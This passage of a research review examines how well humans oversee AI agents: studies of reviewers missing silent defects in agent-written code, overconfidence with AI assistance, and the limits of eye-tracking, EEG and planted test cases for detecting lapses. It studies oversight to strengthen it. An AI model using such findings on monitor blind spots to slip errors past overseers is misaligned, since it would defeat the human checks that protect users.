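People were slightly less confident about their faulty solutions in both rounds, but the difference is too small to be much use. A colleague who rechecked only the solutions rated 3 or lower for confidence would have caught 9 of the 43 faulty ones.

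Seeing their results did not make people noticeably less confident either. One participant had thought all three solutions were fine, learned that one had failed, and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". People did catch far more defects in the second round, but practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone did the rounds in the same order.

### Checks that could not expose the defect

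In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have revealed the defect.

One task was to work out members' balances from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member who was charged £50 and then refunded £50 would have a balance of £50 rather than zero.

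Rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal the defect. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would pass, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To find the defect, people had to test a refund or read the relevant lines and see that they were wrong.

The researchers traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks:

| What people did | Number of tasks |
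|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

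People had recognised the defect in four of the 43 failures. In the other 39, the most common reason they missed it was that they had made only general checks. One participant ran the test cases and the compulsory check, saw both pass, and assumed the code was correct. Another mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases.

A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same. They tested this themselves, and the code failed. Noticing a gap in the evidence is different from noticing that one's mind has wandered.

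The refund defect was in fact the easiest to find, and nine of the 12 people who faced it fixed it. The hardest was in code that merged overlapping classes in a timetable. The code also wrongly merged back-to-back classes, so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 in the same room became one. Only one person in 12 fixed this, although people spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task, compared with 6.1 on the refunds. Their average confidence was still 4.08.

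In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checking an agent that operates a computer also missed errors. Given a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, they overlooked small errors that had a large effect on the result.

### What people knew about their own thoroughness

In *Looks Fine to Me*, people's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. On tasks with silent defects, the average thoroughness rating was 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't.

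People use rating scales differently, so the best evidence comes from comparing each person's own ratings across the two tasks, which is possible for the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Ten rated that task higher, four rated the two tasks equally, and one rated it lower.

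People also rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they spent more time or ran the code more often than they usually did. The correlations were weak (0.26 for time and 0.16 for running the code), but they suggest that people had some idea of how much they had checked, even when they misjudged whether it was enough.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness may partly reflect whether they found a defect. Someone who has just caught one has good reason to feel thorough, much as people who see a mistake infer that their minds had wandered. Finding and fixing a defect also takes time, which could produce some of the link between thoroughness ratings and time spent. To better test whether people notice their own lapses, researchers could look only at the defects that people missed and see whether those who had checked least rated themselves lowest.

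The ratings did not help in comparing one person with another. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend longer on the tasks or run the code more often than those who gave lower ratings. If a reviewer who usually answers 5 answers 3 today, their checking may really have changed, but a colleague who always answers 3 may be checking as well as ever.

### Typing, eye movements and heart rate

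The researchers also recorded typing and cursor movements, tracked people's eyes with smart glasses, and measured heart rate and breathing with a watch. These measurements might show when people have checked poorly, even if they can't tell themselves.

The clearest sign that people would fix a silent defect was how much time they spent not typing. On tasks with a silent defect, they went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed the defect and 43% when they didn't. They probably spent that time reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. How fast they typed and how far they moved the cursor did not distinguish these two groups of tasks.

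The watch mode in ChatGPT agent paused when the user became inactive, but in this experiment the inactive people were often the ones checking properly. A safeguard like this could therefore pause the agent while the user is checking its work. However, users may also be inactive because they are looking at their phones, and the participants probably did this less than they would at work because they were in a laboratory wearing recording glasses.

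People also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the silent defect as on tasks where they didn't (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8). Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking for a problem.

Eye movements differed between tasks where people fixed the defect and tasks where they didn't, but the difference seems to have come largely from comparing different people, so it would be a poor basis for judging whether one person's checking had got worse. People's eyes came to rest 147 times a minute on tasks where they fixed the defect and 167 times where they didn't, and made fewer and smaller jumps where they fixed it. Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, however, the jumps didn't differ reliably in number or size, and their eyes came to rest about seven times a minute more on the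 task where they succeeded.

Heart rate and breathing were even less informative. The glasses' pulse readings were too noisy to use. The watch's measures did not differ reliably between correct and faulty code, or between defects that people fixed and those they missed. Signs of arousal fell gradually over the session, perhaps because people got used to the laboratory. The researchers averaged the readings over whole tasks, which could hide a brief loss of attention.

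### The effect of a visible failure

The interviewee who came across a nonexistent article became more careful afterwards. The researchers tested whether a visible failure has the same effect on a later task by comparing how often people fixed silent defects before and after one. Overall it made no difference, as people fixed 39% of the silent defects they encountered before a visible failure and 40% of those they encountered after.

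The timing may have mattered, though. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjustment for task difficulty.

The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful, and that a single success can undo this. They call the evidence suggestive because only six people had a correct task in between.

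The low figure is also hard to explain as the effect of the failure wearing off, because people should then have gone back to fixing about 39% of the defects. Perhaps correct code is especially reassuring just after a failure. Or those six people may have been weaker programmers, which an adjustment for task difficulty would not correct. The 50% success rate straight after a failure is only modestly better than 39%.

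Visible failures are an unreliable reminder to check closely, because only obvious mistakes cause them. An agent that made fewer obvious mistakes, but still some silent ones, would give its overseers fewer of these reminders.

### Inattention or lack of skill

Some of the people who missed a defect may have lacked the skill to find it, in which case their monitoring had not lapsed.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six people who rated themselves beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no reliable difference. One participant admitted that they understood the expected output but not all of the code, and accepted the code after running the tests. The researchers point out that agents let people produce code they can't check, and that the less experienced programmers were not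 correspondingly less confident.

But skill can't explain all the misses. Even the advanced programmers missed more than four in ten defects. People also fixed 51% of the defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, though they can hardly have become much better programmers between rounds. They did about as many extra checks as in the first round, but recognised the defect more often. So they probably had the skill to catch at least some of the defects they missed in the first round.

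Participants may have been concentrating in the first round and still missed the defect, because they had no reason to suspect one until they saw their results. One participant deliberately limited their effort, saying the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve more. The researchers did not interrupt people to ask what they were thinking about, so the experiment can't separate misses caused by mind wandering from those caused by misplaced trust in the tests or a decision not to bother.

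Giving people a second, careful look at the same code would have helped to separate lapses from lack of skill.

### Judging assertions written by AI

Reviewers may be overconfident even when they have much less to check. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people could review a few assertions instead of all the code an AI writes.

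The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. If an incorrect assertion is the signal, their hit rate was 49% and their false-alarm rate was 26%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6. They also tended to judge assertions correct.

The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and did not reliably differ between right and wrong judgements. AI-written explanations did not improve their judgements overall. Programmers were more confident with an explanation that left out part of what the assertion required than with no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99), even though these incomplete explanations made them less accurate than complete ones did.

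Programmers took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 when they wrongly accepted one. They only had to give a verdict, so none of the extra time went into repairs. This supports the idea that catching an error takes longer than missing it, but the gap is much smaller than in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The two experiments had different results on skill. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience or knowledge of Python improved accuracy. The link with skill in *Looks Fine to Me* depends heavily on six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so it may be less reliable than it looks. It's also possible that experience helps people decide what to test in a larger task but matters less when they judge a single line.

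These results show overconfidence, but not that anyone failed to notice a lapse. The researchers limited each person to ten assertions because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after ten, and they excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Many of the programmers who wrongly accepted an assertion were therefore probably paying attention.

### Overestimating one's score with AI

People who use AI to solve problems can also overestimate how well they have done. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. An earlier sample had averaged 9.5 without AI, and ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.7.

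Before starting, the same people had predicted they would get 16.0 questions right with the AI's help. Working through the questions hardly changed their estimate, and the small change made it less accurate. They seem to have judged their results largely by what they expected of the AI.

Their confidence in individual answers was a little more informative, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately.

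The first experiment did not have its own comparison group working without AI. A second experiment, with 452 people, included one and paid participants for judging their own scores accurately. Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern of results.

AI does not always have this effect. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had used an AI assistant without any further support underestimated their scores by 0.53 questions, and those without AI by 0.93. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they underestimated their scores or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

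The studies may disagree because they tested people differently. Fernandes and colleagues asked people how well they had done together with the AI, so high expectations of ChatGPT could have raised their estimates. Such expectations would have less influence on people's predictions of their own scores on a final test.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose a stronger account of the failure, in which people stop checking rather than check badly. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny.

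The two Wharton School researchers tested the idea with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time.

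Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence from about 65 to 77 out of 100. When the chatbot was right half the time, their accuracy rose by only about five points on average. Their confidence did not reliably fall as they received more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave write that users "may not know when or why they have deferred" to an AI. Such users would not notice that their checking had lapsed, but the experiments did not test this because nobody asked participants whether they had checked the chatbot's answers. Some may have knowingly trusted it. Others may have thought about the puzzle and reached the tempting wrong answer themselves, as people without the chatbot often did.

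In another of the experiments, with 450 people, half were paid for each right answer and told immediately whether they had been right. This half rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half. The same people got both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Overseers of AI agents would often get neither payment for each right answer nor immediate feedback.

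People in that experiment rated their confidence after every puzzle, and a rating ten points higher went with 22% better odds of being right. But they were just as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right, so they could not have used their confidence to tell when the chatbot had misled them.

### The strain of checking

Checking an AI's work can also wear people out. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, a paper by Fan, Liu and colleagues, 60 people did three Python tasks with different kinds of AI coding assistance or none. The assistants reduced workload and made people faster and more accurate, but also gave them code to verify.

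Fan and colleagues measured the burden of verification from signs such as failures, rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities. This burden partly explained why stress and fatigue increased from task to task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the people who caught silent defects also typically paused, so careful checking may contribute to reviewers' fatigue. The review does not report whether tired people knew their checking had got worse.

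### Confidence, thoroughness and noticing a lapse

Most of this research measures whether people judge the result correctly. Far fewer studies have examined whether people judge their own checking correctly, which they must do to notice a lapse.

| Study | What people reported | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Looks Fine to Me*, interviews | Whether they had realised they were checking poorly | Noticing a lapse, from memory |
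| *Looks Fine to Me*, experiment | How thoroughly they had checked | Awareness of their own checking |
| *Looks Fine to Me*, experiment | Confidence that the code was correct | Overconfidence |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Confidence in each judgement | Overconfidence |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Number of right answers, and confidence in each | Overconfidence |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | Predicted score, and confidence in each answer | Over- or underconfidence |
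| Shaw and Nave | Confidence overall or in each answer | Overconfidence |

High confidence in a wrong answer is weak evidence that a person failed to notice a lapse in their checking. They may have checked carefully and still been wrong, or they may have knowingly skipped the check and felt confident because the AI is usually right.

People may be better at describing how they reached a verdict than at judging whether it is right. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each. The programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 cases and were wrong in seven of those, compared with four of the other 38. One programmer who used intuition to accept an assertion said, "maybe I'm missing some subtle detail, but it sounds correct".

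The researchers had chosen some especially difficult functions, and they used the transcripts to decide which judgements involved intuition. But that programmer could tell that the check might be incomplete and accepted the assertion anyway. Asking reviewers what they tested and what they didn't might bring out such doubts, which a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 would not show.

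## What can eye tracking and other sensors detect?

A sensor could catch a lapse while it is happening, even if the overseer doesn't notice it. But sensors record only physical signs, such as where the eyes point or how far the lids have closed, and software must infer from these whether the person is paying attention. Looking away is the easiest lapse to detect, followed by drowsiness and then mind wandering with the eyes on the screen. The hardest to detect is reading the AI's work without really evaluating it.

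### What the sensors record

| Measurement | What it records | Possible sign of a lapse | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Where the eyes point | Eyes off the screen or road | Reading notes or a second screen |
| Fixations and saccades | How long the eyes rest on a point, and their jumps between points | A change from the usual pattern | The task and the screen layout |
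| Blinks | Brief closures of the eyes | More or fewer blinks than usual | Dry air, or the tracker losing the eye |
| Eyelid closure | How long the lids stay mostly shut | A rising share of time | Glasses, lighting, head position |
| Pupil size | The width of the pupil | A change in arousal or mental effort | Brightness |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | Stronger slow rhythms | Muscle movement, sweat |

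*Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026), a review of 34 studies, found that EEG gives the most consistent signs of declining vigilance. Brain rhythms of 4 to 13 cycles a second get stronger as vigilance declines. For the eyes and heart, researchers largely agree on what to measure but not on whether it rises or falls when vigilance drops. To set an alarm, a designer needs to know which direction indicates declining vigilance.

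### Looking away

Gaze direction needs little interpretation, because someone looking at a phone can't be reading an agent's actions. The main difficulty is keeping track of the eyes. Hutt, Krasich and colleagues put inexpensive eye trackers in front of 135 high-school students during biology lessons (*Automated Gaze-Based Mind Wandering Detection during Computerized Learning in Classrooms*). The trackers recorded gaze in 85% of sessions. Within those sessions, they followed both eyes in 75% of cases and at least one eye in 95%.

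A gap in an eye-tracking recording may or may not mean that the person has stopped paying attention. In *Gaze-Based Detection of Thoughts across Naturalistic Tasks*, Rahnuma, Jothiraj and colleagues (2024) recorded seven people doing whatever they liked on a computer. About 10% of the samples could not be classified, for instance because the person blinked or looked away. The researchers left blinks out of their analysis, partly because the tracker could not distinguish them from head movements or glances at the keyboard. A monitoring system will therefore wrongly flag people who look down to type if it counts every gap as inattention, but will miss people who have left the room if it ignores gaps.

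Looking away is not always a lapse. A reviewer may be checking the customer's requirements on another screen, or staring out of the window while working out what the code should do.

### Drowsiness

The usual measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids are at least 70% or 80% closed. *On-Road Detection of Driver Fatigue and Drowsiness during Medium-Distance Journeys* (Salvati, d'Amore and colleagues, 2021) describes PERCLOS as the most reliable indicator of sleepiness, but warns that camera systems work well only when the driver faces straight ahead, and that glasses and changing light can interfere.

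Their own detector used a microphone in the seat to pick up the driver's heartbeat. Three professional drivers made 14 motorway trips of about an hour and a half, and the researchers compared the detector with a PERCLOS score from a dashboard camera. Both methods sorted drivers into three levels of alertness, and their results matched in 63% of 275 comparisons. Most of the mismatches came while a driver was moving from one level to another, which is when a warning would be most useful. The drivers' own ratings were little help, and the researchers concluded that drivers had no clear sense of their state.

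The researchers treated PERCLOS as the correct answer, so the 63% does not measure its accuracy. Their version of PERCLOS also counted yawns and blinks.

Averaging PERCLOS over a minute can hide a short sleep. The four-second microsleep that Buckley and colleagues recorded would raise that minute's PERCLOS by less than seven percentage points. An alarm that responded to any eye closure longer than a second or two would catch it more easily.

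Reported accuracy is much higher for detectors built for air traffic controllers, but they were usually tested on the same people whose data trained them. Aich and colleagues list fatigue detectors that were tested this way and were about 97% accurate. One detector that used face images reached 94% on people it had not seen, though the images came from a dataset rather than working shifts. Another, which combined eye and heart measurements from 36 people in a simulated control tower, had a reported accuracy of 84%, but its performance fell markedly when the researchers tested it on people left out of the training. None of the 34 studies validated a predictive model on live shifts.

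### Mind wandering with the eyes on the screen

Gaze direction doesn't help here, so software has to rely on subtler signs, which vary with the task. Hutt and colleagues note that readers make fewer, longer fixations and blink more when their minds wander. *The eye-mind wandering link* (2020) found shorter, more scattered fixations and larger jumps between them in tasks that keep the gaze near the centre of the screen, but no reliable sign while people watched a film.

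People can blink more or less when their minds wander. *Elevated Blink Rates Predict Mind Wandering* (Riby, Marr and colleagues, 2025) linked off-task thoughts to more blinks, while *Through the Student's Lens* (Xue, Davidesco and colleagues, 2026) linked them to fewer blinks in 15 college students who wore eye-tracking glasses in their normal classes. An overseer may switch between code, plain text and a scrolling log within a minute, so an alarm based on one blink pattern could be wrong for the next window they open.

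Machine learning can combine many weak signs. Sidney D'Mello, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, and his colleagues have built several detectors this way. In *Crossed Eyes*, Bixler and D'Mello had 132 students spend six minutes on each of several tasks, including a Sherlock Holmes story, a video lecture and a silent study of city scenes. Every 90 to 120 seconds, the researchers asked each student whether their mind was wandering. They took up to 50 seconds of eye movements before each question, reduced them to 58 measurements, such as average fixation length, and trained software to predict the student's answer.

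The software's accuracy was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a period when a student reported mind wandering than to one when a student did not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For students it was not trained on, the software's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.72, depending on the task. For new students doing a different task from the one it was trained on, the AUC was between 0.56 and 0.68. The software was therefore only slightly less accurate when the task changed, but it was not very accurate on either test.

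Results also get worse outside the laboratory. Hutt and colleagues scored their classroom detector by F1, which combines the share of lapses the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. The detector scored 0.59 on recordings of students it had not been trained on, compared with 0.24 for chance. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers ran it live with 39 new students, a drop they attribute to how the live system handled missing data.

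*Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It tested 13 kinds of model on 14 datasets, always on people whose data the models had not been trained on. The best models based on eye movements had AUCs from 0.48 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Those based on video of the face reached about 0.6 at most. On one dataset that included face video, eye tracking and physiological signals, combining all three was no better than chance. The researchers who collected that data had found the combination helpful, but they tested it differently.

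A few detectors have done better. Kwok, Kiefer and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-based detection of mind wandering during audio-guided panorama viewing*, reported an AUC of at least 0.80 with 27 people and checked the detector on another 31. Everyone did the same narrow task, looking at a city panorama while listening to a guide. *Mind Wandering in a Multimodal Reading Setting* reported an F1 of 0.80 from eye movements during reading, with a detector designed to work for any user.

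F1 is hard to judge without knowing how often people's minds wandered. In one of Bodonhelyi and colleagues' datasets, 47% of the samples were of mind wandering. A detector that flagged every sample would find all the lapses and be right 47% of the time, for an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.66 for the best model.

### EEG and the problem of new people

EEG measures brain activity more directly than eye tracking does, but its results look much weaker when models are tested on new people. *Mind wandering state detection during video-based learning via EEG* recorded 14 people who either concentrated on a lecture or planned their future while it played. That study reported an AUC of 0.88, but Bodonhelyi and colleagues got 0.59 when they tested on new people. Their best models scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on six of their seven EEG datasets and 0.89 on the other, which had only 12 people in total,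 so its test set can have included very few.

Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. They trained software to recognise the vigilance decrement in some people doing certain tasks, then tested it on different people doing a different task. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat chance for nine of the 14 people.

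Kam, Rahnuma and colleagues (2025), in *Electrophysiological signatures of ongoing thoughts during naturalistic behavior*, recorded EEG while seven people did whatever they chose on a computer, which is closer to office work. They predicted seven features of people's thoughts, including whether they were off task, and scored the predictions from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.43 within people and from 0.14 to 0.31 across people. If both answers were equally common and the errors symmetrical, the across-person scores would correspond to about 57% to 66% correct.

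| Study | Signal | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixler and D'Mello | Eye movements | People | AUC 0.57–0.72 |
| Bixler and D'Mello | Eye movements | People and task | AUC 0.56–0.68 |
| Bodonhelyi and colleagues | Eye movements, five datasets | People | AUC 0.48–0.68 |
| Bodonhelyi and colleagues | EEG, seven datasets | People | AUC 0.51–0.63 in six, 0.89 in one |
| Kamrud and colleagues | EEG | People and task | 64% balanced accuracy |

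Software that monitors an overseer may not need to work on new people, because the same overseer sits at the same desk every day and the software could learn that person's habits. This seems to help, though not for everyone. *Automatic detection of mind wandering in a simulated driving task* (Zhang and Kumada, 2018) found no model based on driving behaviour that worked well on new drivers, but models fitted to individual drivers worked for some of them.

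Tests within one person can also overstate a detector's accuracy. If researchers split a recording at random, the software may train on one minute and be tested on a very similar minute nearby. *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking* avoided this by keeping each block of the experiment together when splitting the data. Its EEG software distinguished focus, mind wandering and blankness with 46% accuracy for the typical person, compared with 37% by chance. Accuracy exceeded 60% for some people but was no better than chance for others, so an employer would have to find out whether the software worked for each overseer.

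Another obstacle, Aich and colleagues point out, is that people can't wear the sensors with the best laboratory results, such as dense arrays of gel electrodes, through a shift. Fewer electrodes may be enough for some purposes. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) classified changes in the vigilance of professional air traffic controllers in a simulator with up to 84% accuracy, which fell only slightly when they used two electrodes.

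### Detectors trained on people's own reports

Most of these detectors learn from examples labelled "attentive" or "wandering". The labels come from self-reports because, according to Bodonhelyi and colleagues, mind wandering has no objective marker. But if overseers could reliably report their own lapses, they would have little need for a detector.

The problem is worst with self-caught reports. A lapse that the participant doesn't notice produces no key press, so the software may learn to treat it as attention. Four of the 14 datasets in the benchmark had labels from self-caught reports, including the one with the best eye-movement result.

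Noticed and unnoticed lapses may produce different sensor readings. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Markers of Self-Caught and Probe-Caught Mind Wandering*, analysed the brain responses of 37 people during a version of the SART. Self-caught wandering was associated with changes in early responses to the digits, and probe-caught wandering with a weaker response at around 400 milliseconds. The two analyses used different comparison periods, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, the results suggest that software trained on key presses reporting self-caught lapses might miss the unnoticed ones, which matter most.

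Thought probes give better labels, but the answers still depend on the person's judgement, which a visible mistake can sway.

Self-reports also distort detectors' scores. Suppose a person lapses in 20 of 100 one-minute windows but reports only 12 of them. A perfect detector would flag all 20, and the researchers would count eight of those flags as false alarms. A detector that flagged only the 12 reported lapses would get a perfect score. Some of the modest scores above may therefore underestimate the detectors, but the reports alone can't show by how much.

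Researchers can avoid this problem by labelling the data by performance. Kamrud and colleagues used declines in speed and accuracy. Rich, Lowe and colleagues (2024), in *Sustaining attention under monitoring conditions*, had people watch moving dots and step in when one was about to hit an obstacle that an automatic system usually protected. Performance fell sharply over time when people had to deflect only 6% of the dots, but not when they had to deflect half. The researchers then used the difference in brain activity between successes and misses to predict performance.

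Performance labels require a task in which researchers know the right response. They also don't distinguish inattention from other reasons a person might miss a target, such as poor eyesight or bad luck. Researchers can also check a detector by testing whether its output predicts an outcome that wasn't used to train it. Hutt and colleagues describe earlier work in which estimates of mind wandering from eye movements correlated with how much people had learned, which suggests that the estimates captured something real.

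### Shallow checking

Shallow checking may leave nothing unusual for a sensor to record. In *Looks Fine to Me*, eye movements did not reliably distinguish a person's good checking from their bad checking.

Aich and colleagues include one study that comes closer. It used the eye movements of 26 people in a simulator to predict which warnings they would miss, and 80% of the predicted misses were real. But the software had trained on data from the same people, and noticing a warning is much simpler than judging whether a program does what a customer wanted.

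Eye tracking can show that a reviewer didn't read something, such as the lines of code that handle refunds, but not that they evaluated it. A reviewer who looked at those lines may have understood them, skimmed them, or stared at them while relying on the tests. An employer could therefore use eye tracking to find work that needs another look, but not to certify the rest.

### How many alarms would be true?

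A detector can have good sensitivity and specificity and still produce mostly false alarms, because attentive periods usually outnumber lapses. The share of alarms that are true is

true share = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, the proportion of windows that contain a lapse.

Suppose a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10 of every 100 one-minute windows contain a lapse. It correctly flags eight of those 10 windows and falsely flags nine of the 90 attentive ones, so slightly fewer than half of its alarms are true. If only two windows in 100 contain a lapse, it averages 1.6 true alarms and 9.8 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is true.

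Those figures are optimistic for detecting mind wandering. The published scores for the best eye-movement result in Bodonhelyi and colleagues' benchmark imply a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of about 58%.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Lapses per 100 windows | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 30 | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| 80% and 90% | 10 | 8 | 9 | 47% |
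| 80% and 90% | 2 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% |
| 72% and 58% | 30 | 22 | 29 | 42% |
| 72% and 58% | 10 | 7 | 38 | 16% |
| 72% and 58% | 2 | 1.4 | 41 | 3% |

The base rate depends on what the detector is meant to catch. Students report mind wandering at roughly 30% of probes, and the pilots in Casner and Schooler's experiment reported it at 36%. At those rates, most of the better detector's alarms would be true, but it would go off in nearly a third of all windows, and few of the lapses it caught would coincide with an error by the AI. Microsleeps are much rarer in rested people, so an alarm for them needs very high specificity. With a base rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%, specificity would have to reach 98.4% for half the alarms to be true.

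If lapses occurred in 2% of windows, the better detector would sound about 55 times over an eight-hour shift, or once every nine minutes, and 47 of those alarms would be false. An overseer could reasonably learn to ignore the alarms.

Designers could wait for two flagged windows in a row before raising an alarm. If the detector's errors were independent, the false-alarm rate in attentive periods would fall from 10% to 1%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because glasses that interfere with the camera will do so again a minute later. A lapse shorter than a minute would also go undetected.

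False alarms may matter less if responding to them is easy. In *Moment-to-Moment Detection of Internal Thought from Eye Vergence Behaviour* (2019), a detector used the angle between the two eyes to warn people when their minds seemed to be wandering. Participants said the alerts made them more aware of mind wandering, and that even the false ones weren't annoying. One participant said that while he was programming, the detector failed to alert him several times when he knew his mind had wandered.

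A fair test would compare a detector with reminders given at random times. If the weaker detector in the table flagged 43% of windows, random reminders at the same rate would coincide with 43% of lapses, compared with 72% for the detector. The detector would still do better than chance, but by much less than its sensitivity suggests.

### What happens after a lapse is detected

Detecting a lapse helps only if someone acts on it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed, and a camera inside the car recorded the operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash found that the operator had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip and looked back at the road only about a second before the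 impact. Uber could review such recordings but rarely did, and it had stopped putting a second operator in the car. Looking away is the easiest lapse to detect, and the camera recorded it before the crash, but nobody who could respond saw the footage in time.

Since July 2024, European Union regulations have required new car models to warn drivers while they are distracted, with July 2026 set as the date for all new cars. At 50 km/h or more, the system must respond when a driver looks down, for instance at a phone in their lap, for longer than 3.5 seconds. A test laboratory can check this, but the standard doesn't cover a driver who is lost in thought with their eyes on the road.

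In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated crashes that involved Autopilot. To check that drivers were attentive, Autopilot had relied heavily on whether their hands moved the steering wheel. The recall added more prominent warnings. Crashes continued, so in April 2024 the agency opened another investigation into whether the warnings were enough.

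Railways have faced the same difficulty for much longer. Many trains have a vigilance device that sounds a buzzer at intervals and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond by pressing a button. An older design, the dead man's pedal, stops the train if the driver's foot comes off it. In 2003, a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, in Australia, and the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The train derailed at high speed, killing seven people, including the driver.

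A button detects a collapsed driver better than a pedal does, because the driver has to press it repeatedly. But pressing it can become a habit, like pressing for every digit in the SART or clicking "approve". A press shows that the driver noticed the buzzer and could move a hand, but it doesn't show that they were watching the signals.

Aich and colleagues describe two experimental systems that monitored air traffic controllers by EEG and, instead of warning them, automatically adjusted how much of the work was automated. Both worked only in simulators, with 12 and 14 people and software calibrated to each person, and neither study reported the detector's sensitivity or false-alarm rate. Aich and colleagues say a system is ready for use only if researchers have tested it on new people and on real shifts, published those error rates, and specified what an alarm will trigger. No study in their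 review met all four conditions.

Software can often pause an AI agent safely, an option that aircraft and trains don't offer. Suppose each alarm stopped the agent for 30 seconds while the overseer reread the last minute of its work. The better detector's 55 alarms would take up about 28 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The weaker detector's roughly 200 alarms would take up an hour and 40 minutes, and an overseer interrupted that often might soon dismiss the pauses without rereading anything.

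## What can planted test cases show?

A planted test case, or catch trial, is a known error that an employer slips into the work to see whether the reviewer catches it. It can test whether the reviewer really evaluated the work, which sensors can't show. It can expose shallow checking as well as drowsiness or a glance at a phone, because any of these can make a reviewer miss the error.

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something like planted test cases for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use the method more widely than anyone else.

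### Weapons projected into real bags

Airport security screeners search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags.

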